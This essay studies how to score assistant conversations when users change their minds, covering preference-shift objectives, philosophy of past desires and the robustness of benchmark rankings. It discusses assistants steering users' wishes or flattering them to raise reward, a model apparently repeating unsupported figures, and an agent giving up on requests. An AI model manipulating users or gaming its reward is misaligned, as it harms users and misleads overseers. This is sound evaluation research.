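Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result about real-time reward for cases with two reward functions, no chance events and a change that the system can't undo. If the person's long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best the system could achieve without it, real-time reward favours the change once the horizon is long enough. Shortening the horizon removes some of these incentives but can create others. For example, a recommender that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait because it ignores the trust it loses later.

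Under initial reward, the system leaves the normal Bob alone, which seems right. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, optimizing initial reward means keeping him one, and converting him back if he recovers. Carroll and colleagues call this *lock-in*. Asking Bob again later may not help, since a locked-in Bob would still ask for conspiracy theories.

Initial reward can also push people away from their starting preferences. For example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and his assistant could motivate him to become one. Once he is a poet, he hates it and values each step at −10. Under initial reward, the assistant would still encourage him to keep writing.

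### How closely the scoring rules match

Initial reward resembles scoring only the opening request, and final reward resembles scoring only the goals the user still wants. Real-time reward most closely resembles the turn-by-turn grading in Trip+. It is also similar to counting every goal equally and judging each outcome at the time.

The match is loose because Bob's two selves disagree about the same events, whereas the office worker has several goals side by side. Her email is a separate goal, not a new opinion of the itinerary. She didn't mention it at the start, but she needed the Friday off and would have valued the email if asked. Initial reward would count it, but the opening-only rule leaves it out. Final reward would count an hour she lost to B's useless first answer if she still minded at the end, but the still-wanted rule drops that hour along with the Lisbon goal.

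A more important difference is that the friend's message changed what the office worker knew, but perhaps not what she cared about, which was a weekend with her friend. If she had known at the start that they would meet in Porto, she would have asked for a Porto itinerary. Carroll and colleagues leave open whether a change of belief counts as a change of reward function. If the grader combines her initial values with what she learned later, the early and late judgements agree about Porto and the ambiguity disappears. Many changes of plan in conversations are probably like this, and in those cases the user's latest request is the best guide to what she wanted all along.

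### Five other objectives

Carroll and colleagues also examine five less obvious objectives, and find a flaw in each.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Natural shifts | The person as she would probably have become without the AI | Gives up on improving her values beyond that, and can still push Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time | The person at each step, but the AI may not alter how her evaluations develop | Often permits little except inaction |
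| Myopic | The person at each step, while the AI looks only one step ahead | Still favours clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged | One reward function, chosen as the correct one | Someone has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every reward function the person could come to have | Often permits nothing except inaction |

Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD, which has two requirements. First, every possible version of the person must find the system's behaviour at least as good as inaction. Second, among the options that pass, the system must pick one where no alternative would be better for one version without being worse for another. In Bob's case only inaction passes, because the normal Bob objects to any conspiracy theories. They suggest that such a result may be a reason to ask whether anyone should build the system.

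The Lisbon conversation has the opposite problem. Suppose two versions of the office worker both want the email, but one wants the Lisbon itinerary and the other wants the Porto itinerary. With equal weights, A scores 0.75 for the first version and 0.25 for the second, B scores 0.2 and 0.7, and C scores 0.6 for both. All three assistants are better than no help, since she can ignore an itinerary she doesn't need. None of them is at least as good as another for both versions, so ParetoUD accepts all three and can't rank them.

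If the assistant also has to book a non-refundable hotel room, the requirement becomes far too strict. A room in Porto is a loss to the version of the user who is going to Lisbon, and a room in Lisbon is a loss to the version who is going to Porto. The assistant could not book either room, even after she has told it which city she is going to.

### Philosophers on past desires

Carroll and colleagues adapted Derek's story from *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984), in which Parfit uses himself as the example. Between the ages of 7 and 24, Parfit wanted most of all to be a poet, even if he later stopped wanting to. Then he lost the desire, without deciding that poetry was any less worthwhile. If a rational person should try to fulfil all the desires of his whole life, Parfit has a strong reason to write poems now. He thinks most people would find that hard to believe.

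Some past desires are easier to dismiss than others. A person who wants to swim when the moon rises may want this only if she still feels like it then. If she no longer does, the desire lapses. Parfit thinks that a person who changes her mind about what is worth wanting can usually ignore the desires she lost as a result, unless she regards the change as a corruption. His wish to be a poet is a hard case because it was neither conditional nor based on a judgement he now rejects.

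Parfit argues against the theory that people should give equal weight to their desires at all times. If past desires lose their force because they are past, he argues, it is hard to explain why future desires should already have force. He concludes that people have to act on the values they hold now, even if they expect to hold others later. Luper, in *Past Desires and the Dead*, doubts Parfit's case that we have no reason to fulfil desires we no longer care about. But even if Parfit is right, his argument gives no special authority to a person's last wishes, because it applies at every moment, including when the office worker asked for a Lisbon itinerary.

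Bykvist (2022), in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, asks how good each period of a life is for the person who lives it. Suppose that in her youth a woman rates her adventurous life at 4 and the quiet old age ahead of her at 1. When she is old, she rates the quiet life at 2 and her youth at 1. Bykvist's answer, *diagonalism*, is that each period is as good for her as she rates it while living it, so her youth was better, by 4 to 2. The name comes from a table with a row for each time she holds an attitude and a column for each period the attitude is about. Only the entries on the diagonal count. Real-time reward uses the same diagonal, R_k(k).

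The earlier article *Prudence for changing selves* (Bykvist, 2006) discusses someone who will wish she were single if she marries and wish she were married if she doesn't. There too, what matters is how she feels about a life while she is leading it.

Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, objects that people can care now about what happens at another time. In the example, a young person values her adventurous youth at 10 and her coming quiet old age at −5. In old age, she values them at −3 and 7. Diagonalism scores the two periods 10 and 7. Adding up the attitudes she holds *during* each period gives 5 and 4, and adding up her attitudes *about* each period gives 7 and 2. Moreno thinks the first sum measures how well off she is at a time, and the second measures how good that time is for her overall.

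But an attitude counts in this way only if it is really about the other time. Someone who loves grapes, but knows she will come to dislike them, probably doesn't care now whether her older self gets any.

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, combines the selves instead of choosing between them:

Value of an option = sum over possible states of the world of P(state) × (α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + … + αₙUₙ)

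Each U is the value that one past, present or future self puts on the option's result in that state, and each α is that self's weight. P is how likely the present self thinks the state is. Pettigrew finds that rationality hardly limits the weights, and he rejects the claim he attributes to Richard Brandt that past selves must always get zero. In his example, Blandine wanted for years to be a musician and gave up time with friends to practise and study. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music and turned to physics. She has her place at university because of those sacrifices, so Pettigrew thinks she may give her earlier wishes some weight. He thinks she is obliged to if her past selves made the sacrifices without seeking anything in return.

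Pettigrew also warns against mistaking a passing state for a change of values. A lifelong atheist, terrified on his deathbed, feels drawn to call a priest. On Pettigrew's account, the man's values haven't changed, but fear is stopping him from acting on them. Something similar may be true of a user who says "fine, leave it" after three failed attempts, or of the office worker when she rates Porto low because the change of plan annoys her.

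### A goal dropped ten minutes ago

Parfit's question about poetry is like asking whether an assistant should keep improving the Lisbon itinerary after the friend's message, which it clearly shouldn't. A grader, however, judges whether the assistant did its job while the user wanted the itinerary. Parfit may have no reason to write poems now, but a teacher who helped him write good ones at 15 still taught him well. So the philosophical case for ignoring past desires matters for what an assistant should do next, and much less for whether its earlier work deserves credit.

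Diagonalism's answer depends on which period is used. In the first minutes of the chat, the office worker was glad to have A's complete itinerary. During the weekend she will be in Porto, and only B's itinerary for Porto is complete. The weekend seems the better period to use, because people want an itinerary for the trip, not for the pleasure of reading it. For a user who enjoys trading story ideas with an assistant, the right period would be the chat. Bykvist's framework covers only what people want for its own sake, so it fits the story ideas better than the itinerary.

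Pettigrew's formula also favours Porto, whatever weight the earlier self gets. It averages the values of all the selves but uses only the present self's beliefs. The office worker wanted to see her friend, and she now knows the friend will be in Porto.

The weights matter only if her values change. Suppose the friend leaves the city up to her, and she simply comes to prefer Porto. If α is the weight of her earlier self, and each self counts the email and her preferred itinerary equally, the scores are:

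A = 0.25 + 0.5α

B = 0.7 − 0.5α

C = 0.6

B wins when α is below 0.2, A wins when it is above 0.7, and C wins in between. Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves who share the present self's memories, beliefs and values. The user's self of ten minutes ago shared nearly all of them, which would put α near 0.5 and make C the winner. But he also considers what past selves sacrificed, and this favours a lower α because her earlier self sacrificed only a little typing. A user who has spent three weeks on a novel before asking the assistant to turn it into a film script is much closer to Blandine.

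How long someone holds a preference is also a weaker sign of its depth in a chat than over a life. *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight* examines how much a preference's duration matters. Parfit considers a man who worked for fifty years to save Venice before losing interest, and the length of time suggests how deep his desire was. The office worker's wish for a Lisbon itinerary ended after ten minutes only because that was when her friend wrote. A slower assistant might have done less work in those ten minutes, so the wish would have lasted longer relative to the work, but that is no reason to give it more weight.

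Like the wish to swim, most requests to an assistant carry an unspoken condition. They apply unless the user says otherwise, so later instructions can replace them without wronging anybody. Alice's first instruction is an exception because she meant it to apply to her own later requests. Such instructions would be worthless if a grader always followed the last message, but always following the first would leave Alice no way to change her mind. An assistant could reasonably remind her of the instruction before ordering the food, and a grader could give credit for that.

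### Changes of mind the assistant caused

Pettigrew (2021) observes in *Autonomy for Changing Selves* that a person's values can change because of outside forces or from within. The most important case for scoring is one where the assistant causes the change and the change raises the assistant's score.

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing how a person's evaluations change with how they would have changed if the system had done nothing. By that definition, none of the three assistants influenced the move to Porto. But the definition also covers influence that serves the user well, such as when an assistant correctly tells her that every hotel in Lisbon is full and she chooses Porto instead.

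A more useful test is whether the user would have accepted the change at the start if she had known the relevant facts. Suppose an assistant wrongly says that Porto has no vegetarian restaurants. The office worker drops her requirement for one, and the itinerary meets the other four. The outcome scores 1 against her final wishes and 0.8 against her original requirements. The lower score is fairer because she dropped the requirement because of the assistant's error. If she had dropped it because she had started eating fish, the score should be 1.

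The test fails when an assistant changes a user's tastes without misleading her. Suppose it praises her rough draft so warmly that she no longer wants it edited. She has learned nothing false, but the praise saved the assistant some work. Scoring by her earlier wish would penalise the assistant, but it would also penalise a tutor whose student comes to love a subject she used to find dull. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob's case, where a different story with identical numbers can make the influence look desirable. Because the scores alone don't show what kind of influence occurred, the grader has to judge it.

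It is uncertain how often assistants steer users in this way, but training on human feedback gives them an incentive to do so. Carroll and colleagues liken the usual method to final reward, because people compare a model's replies after reading them. A model can therefore gain by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. They cite earlier research on flattery by language models as consistent with this. But a model can win a rater's approval without changing what she wants.

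The influence that Kim and colleagues found in real conversations comes closer, but they don't trace it to training on user feedback, and users may have welcomed much of it. Benchmarks with scripted changes of mind, such as IntentFlux, can't detect steering, because the script fixes what the user will want regardless of what the assistant does.

To test this directly, researchers would randomly assign users to two versions of an assistant that differ only in whether developers trained them on user ratings. They would record each user's goals before the chat and ask again a day later. If users of the rating-trained version dropped more of their goals during the chat, and wanted them again the next day, the training would be the likely cause.

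Steering matters more when the score is a training reward than when it only compares finished assistants. A grader comparing assistants can correct for the false claim about restaurants after spotting it. In training, the assistant learns to make more such claims each time the grader misses one. It is therefore safer to base part of the reward on what users said they wanted before the assistant replied, even if comparisons of finished assistants use the users' latest wishes.

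## When the choice of rule changes which assistant wins

Someone comparing finished assistants has to choose a scoring rule, and in the Lisbon conversation the winner depends on that choice. The highest score in each row is in bold.

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening request only | **1** | 0 | 0.6 |
| Last goal only | 0 | **1** | 0.6 |
| Still-wanted goals, equally | 0.25 | **0.7** | 0.6 |
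| All goals, equally | 0.5 | 0.467 | **0.6** |
| All-pass, threshold 0.5 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| Minimum | 0 | 0 | **0.6** |
| Importance, rated as she raises each goal | **0.8** | 0.18 | 0.6 |
| Importance, rated at the end | 0.15 | **0.82** | 0.6 |
| Recency, each goal counting twice the one before | 0.286 | **0.686** | 0.6 |
| Still-wanted goals with penalty, λ = 0.1 | 0.25 | **0.6** | 0.56 |
| Still-wanted goals with penalty, λ = 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.2 | **0.4** |
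| Still-wanted goals with penalty, λ = 1 | **0.25** | −0.3 | 0.2 |

B comes first in five rows, C in four and A in three. These counts mean little because they depend on which rules are in the table. Adding three more recency rules with steep weights would give B eight wins, but we would learn nothing more about B.

### When a reversal is possible

Suppose assistants X and Y have the same list of goals, and the grader gives both the same weights, which add up to 1. X's lead over Y is:

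X − Y = w₁(x₁ − y₁) + w₂(x₂ − y₂) + … + wₙ(xₙ − yₙ)

If X does at least as well as Y on every goal, none of these terms is negative, so no choice of weights can put Y ahead. If Y does better on at least one goal, giving that goal all the weight puts Y ahead. The weights can therefore change which assistant wins only if each assistant does better than the other on at least one goal. Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009) prove this in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices* for measures such as the Human Development Index, which averages a country's scores for health, education and income.

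An assistant that does at least as well as another on every goal can't lose to it under the all-pass rule, the minimum rule or the plain sum, because a better outcome never lowers those scores. But it can lose if the weights depend on what the user did. Suppose one assistant gets a spreadsheet formula completely wrong, and its user gives up on that goal. Another gets the formula partly right, for an outcome of 0.4, and its user leaves the goal open. Both then write a perfect summary. If the score averages only the goals the user still wants, the first assistant scores 1 and the second 0.7, although the second did better on the formula.

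In the Lisbon conversation, the conditions are:

A beats C when w₁ + 0.5w₂ > 0.6

B beats C when w₃ + 0.4w₂ > 0.6

Both can't be true at once, because adding them would give w₁ + 0.9w₂ + w₃ > 1.2, and the weights add up to only 1. If every possible set of weights were equally likely, C would win 41% of the time, A 32% and B 27%. But a grader who knows that the office worker is going to Porto has no reason to treat every set as equally likely.

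Foster and colleagues also measure how far the weights can move before two options change places. Starting from the chosen weights, the grader shifts towards giving everything to a single goal. The order is safe up to this fraction of the way:

r = current lead / (current lead + the other assistant's largest advantage on any one goal)

With equal weights, C leads A by 0.1, and A's largest advantage over C is 0.4, on the Lisbon itinerary, so r = 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. C's lead over B is slightly more robust, with r = 0.25. That lead disappears when Porto has half the weight and the other two goals have a quarter each, which is not an extreme view of what she needed.

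Real comparisons are often less sensitive to the choice of rule than this. Using Human Development Index data for 177 countries, Foster and colleagues found that 69.8% of the comparisons between two countries could not be reversed by any set of weights. Among the ten highest-ranked countries, however, this was true of only 4 comparisons out of 45. In a later article, *Composite Indices*, Foster, McGillivray and Seth link the share of irreversible comparisons to how closely the components are associated. If assistants that are good at one kind of goal tend to be good at others, most comparisons between them should also be irreversible. The exceptions would mostly be close contests, which are usually what a company faces when choosing between the best two or three assistants.

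### Nine models on the same three-request test

Gholami and colleagues published enough detail about their ToolTurns benchmark to test whether the choice of rule changes which assistant wins. Each of its 2,620 conversations starts with a vague request, such as asking when the next big game is. In this example, the simulated user means a Los Angeles Lakers game in October, but says so only if the assistant asks. After getting an answer, the user makes two follow-up requests. A language model then judges whether the assistant fully met each of the three requests. Its judgements agreed fairly well with human ones, with a kappa of 0.68.

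Every model scores much lower under the all-pass rule than under the pooled rate (39.8% instead of 69.6% for the best, Claude Opus 4.8), but their order hardly changes, with a correlation of 0.97 between the two rankings.

Gholami and colleagues also give each model's success rate on the first, second and third requests, but don't rank the models by these rates. Ranking the models by the first and third rates shows how they would place under the opening-only and last-goal rules.

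| Model | All requests pooled | All three met | First request only | Last request only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 7 | 8 | 7= | 8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| GPT-OSS | 9 | 9 | 7= | 9 |

The top four models never change places. GPT-5.4-mini rises from ninth on the first request to seventh on the last only because two other models get worse faster. Its success rate falls from 57.6% to 55.5%, while GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS both fall from 65.2% to about 50%.

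The condition for reversals explains most of this stability. The nine models form 36 pairs, and in 31 of them one model did at least as well as the other on the first, second and third requests, so no weighting by position can reverse the order of their average scores. Gemma 4 could take first place from Opus because it was a tenth of a percentage point ahead on the second request, but only if that request had more than about 92% of the weight.

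This covers only weights that depend on a request's position. If one model were better at the requests that mattered most to users, weighting by importance could still change which model ranks higher.

The last column is also less reliable than the others, because the judge receives only the part of the conversation that belongs to the current request. In one conversation, Gemma 4 looked up a user's cryptocurrency wallet and correctly reported the result. The user then asked for a breakdown, a second lookup returned nothing, and Gemma repeated the earlier figures. The judge marked them as fabricated because it hadn't received the first lookup. Its verdict may still have been right, since Gemma never explained why the two lookups gave different results. Gholami and colleagues don't know how much this limitation affects the models' scores on follow-ups or their ranking.

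Rankings are similarly stable on other benchmarks. The five best models tested by Ye and colleagues rank in the same order whether they are scored by the importance-weighted share of requirements they meet or by the all-pass rate. *UniDial-EvalKit* (2026), a toolkit for running conversation benchmarks, compared ways of combining scores on an instruction-following test. GPT-5.4's score ranged from 55.4% using the worst results to 100% using the best, but the models' order stayed much the same.

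The first two places did change, though. Averaging the instructions within each turn and then taking the worst turn put GPT-5.4 ahead of Gemma 4, by 75.5% to 75.0%. Taking the worst instruction within each turn and then the worst turn put Gemma 4 ahead, by 55.8% to 55.4%. These gaps are small enough to be due to chance. Still, a high correlation between rankings doesn't guarantee the same winner. *BenchScope* (2026) reports a leaderboard of 4,576 models on which dropping one of six tests left the ranking almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.946, but moved the leader to fourth.

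### When the winner changes

In ToolTurns, changing what the judge looks for alters the ranking of assistants more than changing how the results are combined. In a second set of scores, the judge rates each conversation for consistency, relevance, efficiency, correctness and adaptability. The ranking by these ratings correlates at only 0.23 with the ranking by requests met. GPT-5.4-mini comes first on the ratings and eighth on requests met.

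In one conversation, a user asked about the Samsung Galaxy S23, but the list of brands the models could look up stopped at Lenovo. GPT-5.4-mini replied that it couldn't find Samsung and gave up on all three requests. It scored 0.925 for quality, partly because it never contradicted its sources. Opus called the database unreliable and answered from its own knowledge, meeting all three requests but scoring 0.60 for quality.

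*AgentChangeBench* shows a similar difference. On airline tasks where the customer's goal changes, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of the changes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 79.2%, but Claude had the higher task success score, 69.9% against 59.5%. The rankings can differ because the benchmark counts an agent as recovered if it acknowledges the new goal and doesn't transfer the customer to a human, even if it doesn't achieve the goal. The task success score is a weighted average of taking the right actions (45%), following instructions and policy (30%), and giving the customer the right information (25%).

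A company that gave recovery more than about 44% of the weight in a combined score would choose GPT-4o. That choice would be hard to justify to a customer who wants a flight changed, since acknowledging the request is only the first step. The recovery figures also need some caution, because the paper gives the rate for one type of simulated customer as 75.6% in a table and 92.2% in the text, a bigger discrepancy than the gap between the two models.

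*Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026), a test of agents doing bank work, provides a closer example of two scoring rules disagreeing. In 25 of its 50 tasks, a simulated bank employee supplies information, approves payments and sometimes revises the instructions. Four models attempted each task eight times. The mean score includes partial credit, but an attempt that breaks a mandatory requirement scores 0. A full pass requires everything to be right.

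| Tasks with a simulated employee | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Opus 5.5 | Grok 4.7 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.510 | **0.538** | 0.426 | 0.439 |
| Attempts fully passed | 36.5% | **44.0%** | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Tasks passed at least once in eight | 19 | 18 | **22** | 14 |
| Tasks passed all eight times | 1 | 2 | 0 | **5** |

Gemini is second on mean score but ties for last on full passes, while Sol is third on mean score and second on full passes. This is because 31 of Gemini's 200 attempts earned partial credit, compared with only 3 of Sol's, and Gemini's partial scores averaged about 0.94. Whether Gemini's near misses deserve that much credit depends on what went wrong, since a missing note in a file is easier to fix than a payment to the wrong person.

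Scoring repeated attempts produces two more winners. Grok passed more tasks at least once than any other model, but it passed none every time. Sol failed 11 tasks on every attempt, but it passed 5 on all eight attempts, more than any other model. Someone who can check the work and try again might prefer Grok, while someone who needs the same task done correctly every day might prefer Sol for the tasks it can do.

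With only 25 tasks, the differences between the models could be due to chance. The lead also depends on the judge. Sol did the original grading, and when Opus graded the same attempts, Gemini moved ahead on mean score, 0.571 to 0.566. Rupawalla's results therefore show how partial credit can change a ranking, but not which model is best.

*The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam et al., 2026) reports another such reversal among agents that made documents, spreadsheets and slides. A text-only version of GPT-5.5 fully completed 20.6% of the checkpoints, compared with 16.7% for a version of Claude Opus 4.7 that could also see the screen. With partial credit, Opus was slightly ahead, by 42.5% to 41.9%. Partial credit can overstate the quality of such work. One slide deck received more than half credit but was too messy to present.

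### Stable averages, unstable verdicts

Two rules can give the same average score but different scores for most conversations. Suppose two assistants each have the same 100 conversations, with two goals per conversation.

| Conversations | X meets | Y meets |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | First goal only | Last goal only |
| 40 | Last goal only | First goal only |
| 20 | Both goals | Neither goal |

X meets the first goal in 60 of the 100 conversations and Y in 40. The same is true of the last goal, so X wins 60 to 40 whichever of the two the grader scores. But switching from the first goal to the last changes the winner in 80 conversations. These changes cancel out because half favour X and half favour Y. They wouldn't cancel out if X always did better on the first goal and Y always did better on the last, as A and B do in the Lisbon conversation.

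The ToolTurns conversation about the Lakers game is a real case. GPT-4o-mini met only the last of the three requests, and Opus met only the second. They tie if all requests count equally, but GPT-4o-mini wins if only the last one counts. GPT-5.4-mini met two requests and beat them both, although the share of requests it met over the whole benchmark was 13.3 percentage points lower than Opus's. Opus failed the first request, which asked for a date and a start time, because it gave a date but said it couldn't confirm the time. A judge that allowed partial credit would probably have scored Opus higher on that request.

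Changing the rule can also change many individual verdicts. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how models respond to people in crisis, normally grades only the final reply. Giving credit for anything the model did anywhere in the conversation would mark an additional 13.5% of the criteria as met and reduce agreement with clinicians from a kappa of 0.81 to 0.61. But the clinicians were told to grade the final reply, so their agreement can't show which rule is better.

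Stable averages may be enough for a company choosing one assistant for all its users. But training methods like GRPO compare individual conversations on the same task. In the example with X and Y, changing the rule would reverse which conversation the training rewards in 80 of 100 cases, even though the overall comparison stays the same. A team that picks out the worst conversations to read would also get a different set under each rule.

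### Follow-ups are not changes of mind

The stable rankings in ToolTurns are weak evidence about conversations like the Lisbon one. The simulated user is instructed to build on earlier answers and generally keep the same core goal. Someone who asks when a game is and then where to watch it still wants to know both. Because the follow-ups add to the earlier requests instead of replacing them, scoring only the goals the user still has would give much the same result as scoring all of them.

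Models that handle ordinary instructions well may still do badly when the user's goal changes. In *TurnFlow* (2026), nine models attempted 490 scenarios. Each model passed between 87% and 96% of the scenarios that only required keeping track of several constraints. The average pass rate was 25% on scenarios where the user's goal shifted.

The best model also depended on the kind of scenario. Kimi-K3 did best on goal shifts and had the highest total, with 292 passes to the runner-up's 288. The runner-up did best when the user's requirements conflicted, so a test with more conflicts and fewer goal shifts could put it first. A benchmark's mix of scenarios works like a set of weights, even if its designers didn't mean to treat one kind of difficulty as more important than another.

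None of this measures how often opening-only, equal and still-wanted scoring disagree when users change their minds. To measure this, a benchmark would need to grade the replaced goals as well as the final ones, but most tests of changing requests grade only the final goal. Until one does, the high correlations from ToolTurns are good evidence about series of related requests but weak evidence about changes of plan.

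### What to report instead of one number

The most useful data to publish are the outcome of each goal and how the goal ended, because anyone who prefers another rule can then use it to calculate the score. For thousands of conversations, this could be a data file with a short table of results by type of goal. Conversations in which the user replaced a goal should have their own row, because an average can hide poor results on a small group.

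Most readers will still want a headline figure, and reporting two is better than reporting one. A sensible pair is the average over all goals and the average over the goals the user still wants. In the Lisbon conversation, C leads on the first and B on the second, so the result depends on whether the replaced itinerary counts. For a test like ToolTurns, in which users rarely replace anything, the share of requests met and the all-pass rate would be more informative. The evaluator should choose the pair before seeing the scores, so that a company can't try many rules and publish the two that favour its own assistant.

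The evaluator can also report the range of weights over which a ranking holds. Seth and McGillivray suggest agreeing on the lowest and highest acceptable weight for each component and checking whether the order changes within those ranges. Because the score is a weighted sum, the evaluator only has to check the extreme combinations of weights. For the Lisbon conversation, suppose the evaluators agree that the replaced itinerary should get at most 0.2 of the weight and the email between 0.1 and 0.3, with the rest for Porto. B's lowest score is then 0.62, so it beats C throughout the range. If the replaced itinerary could get up to 0.3, B's score could fall to 0.52 and C would sometimes win.

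Some benchmarks already do a simpler version of this. *StoreBench* (2026), which tests agents running an online shop, recalculates its results with three sets of weights. The top four models and the last one keep their places, and only closely matched models in the middle swap. *Epistemic Stance Flexibility Probing* (2026), which tests how models change register when prompted, also identifies which parts of its ranking to trust. The same four models take the top four places under every rule it tried, but the order within the top three depends on the weights.

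Trying a range of weights doesn't show how much the ranking depends on which conversations were sampled, so the evaluator should also redraw the sample many times and recalculate the ranking each time. Repeated attempts at one task should be redrawn as a group, as in Rupawalla's analysis, because eight attempts at one banking task are not eight separate tasks. If the leader changes from one redraw to the next even with fixed weights, the evaluator needs more conversations before debating which rule to use.
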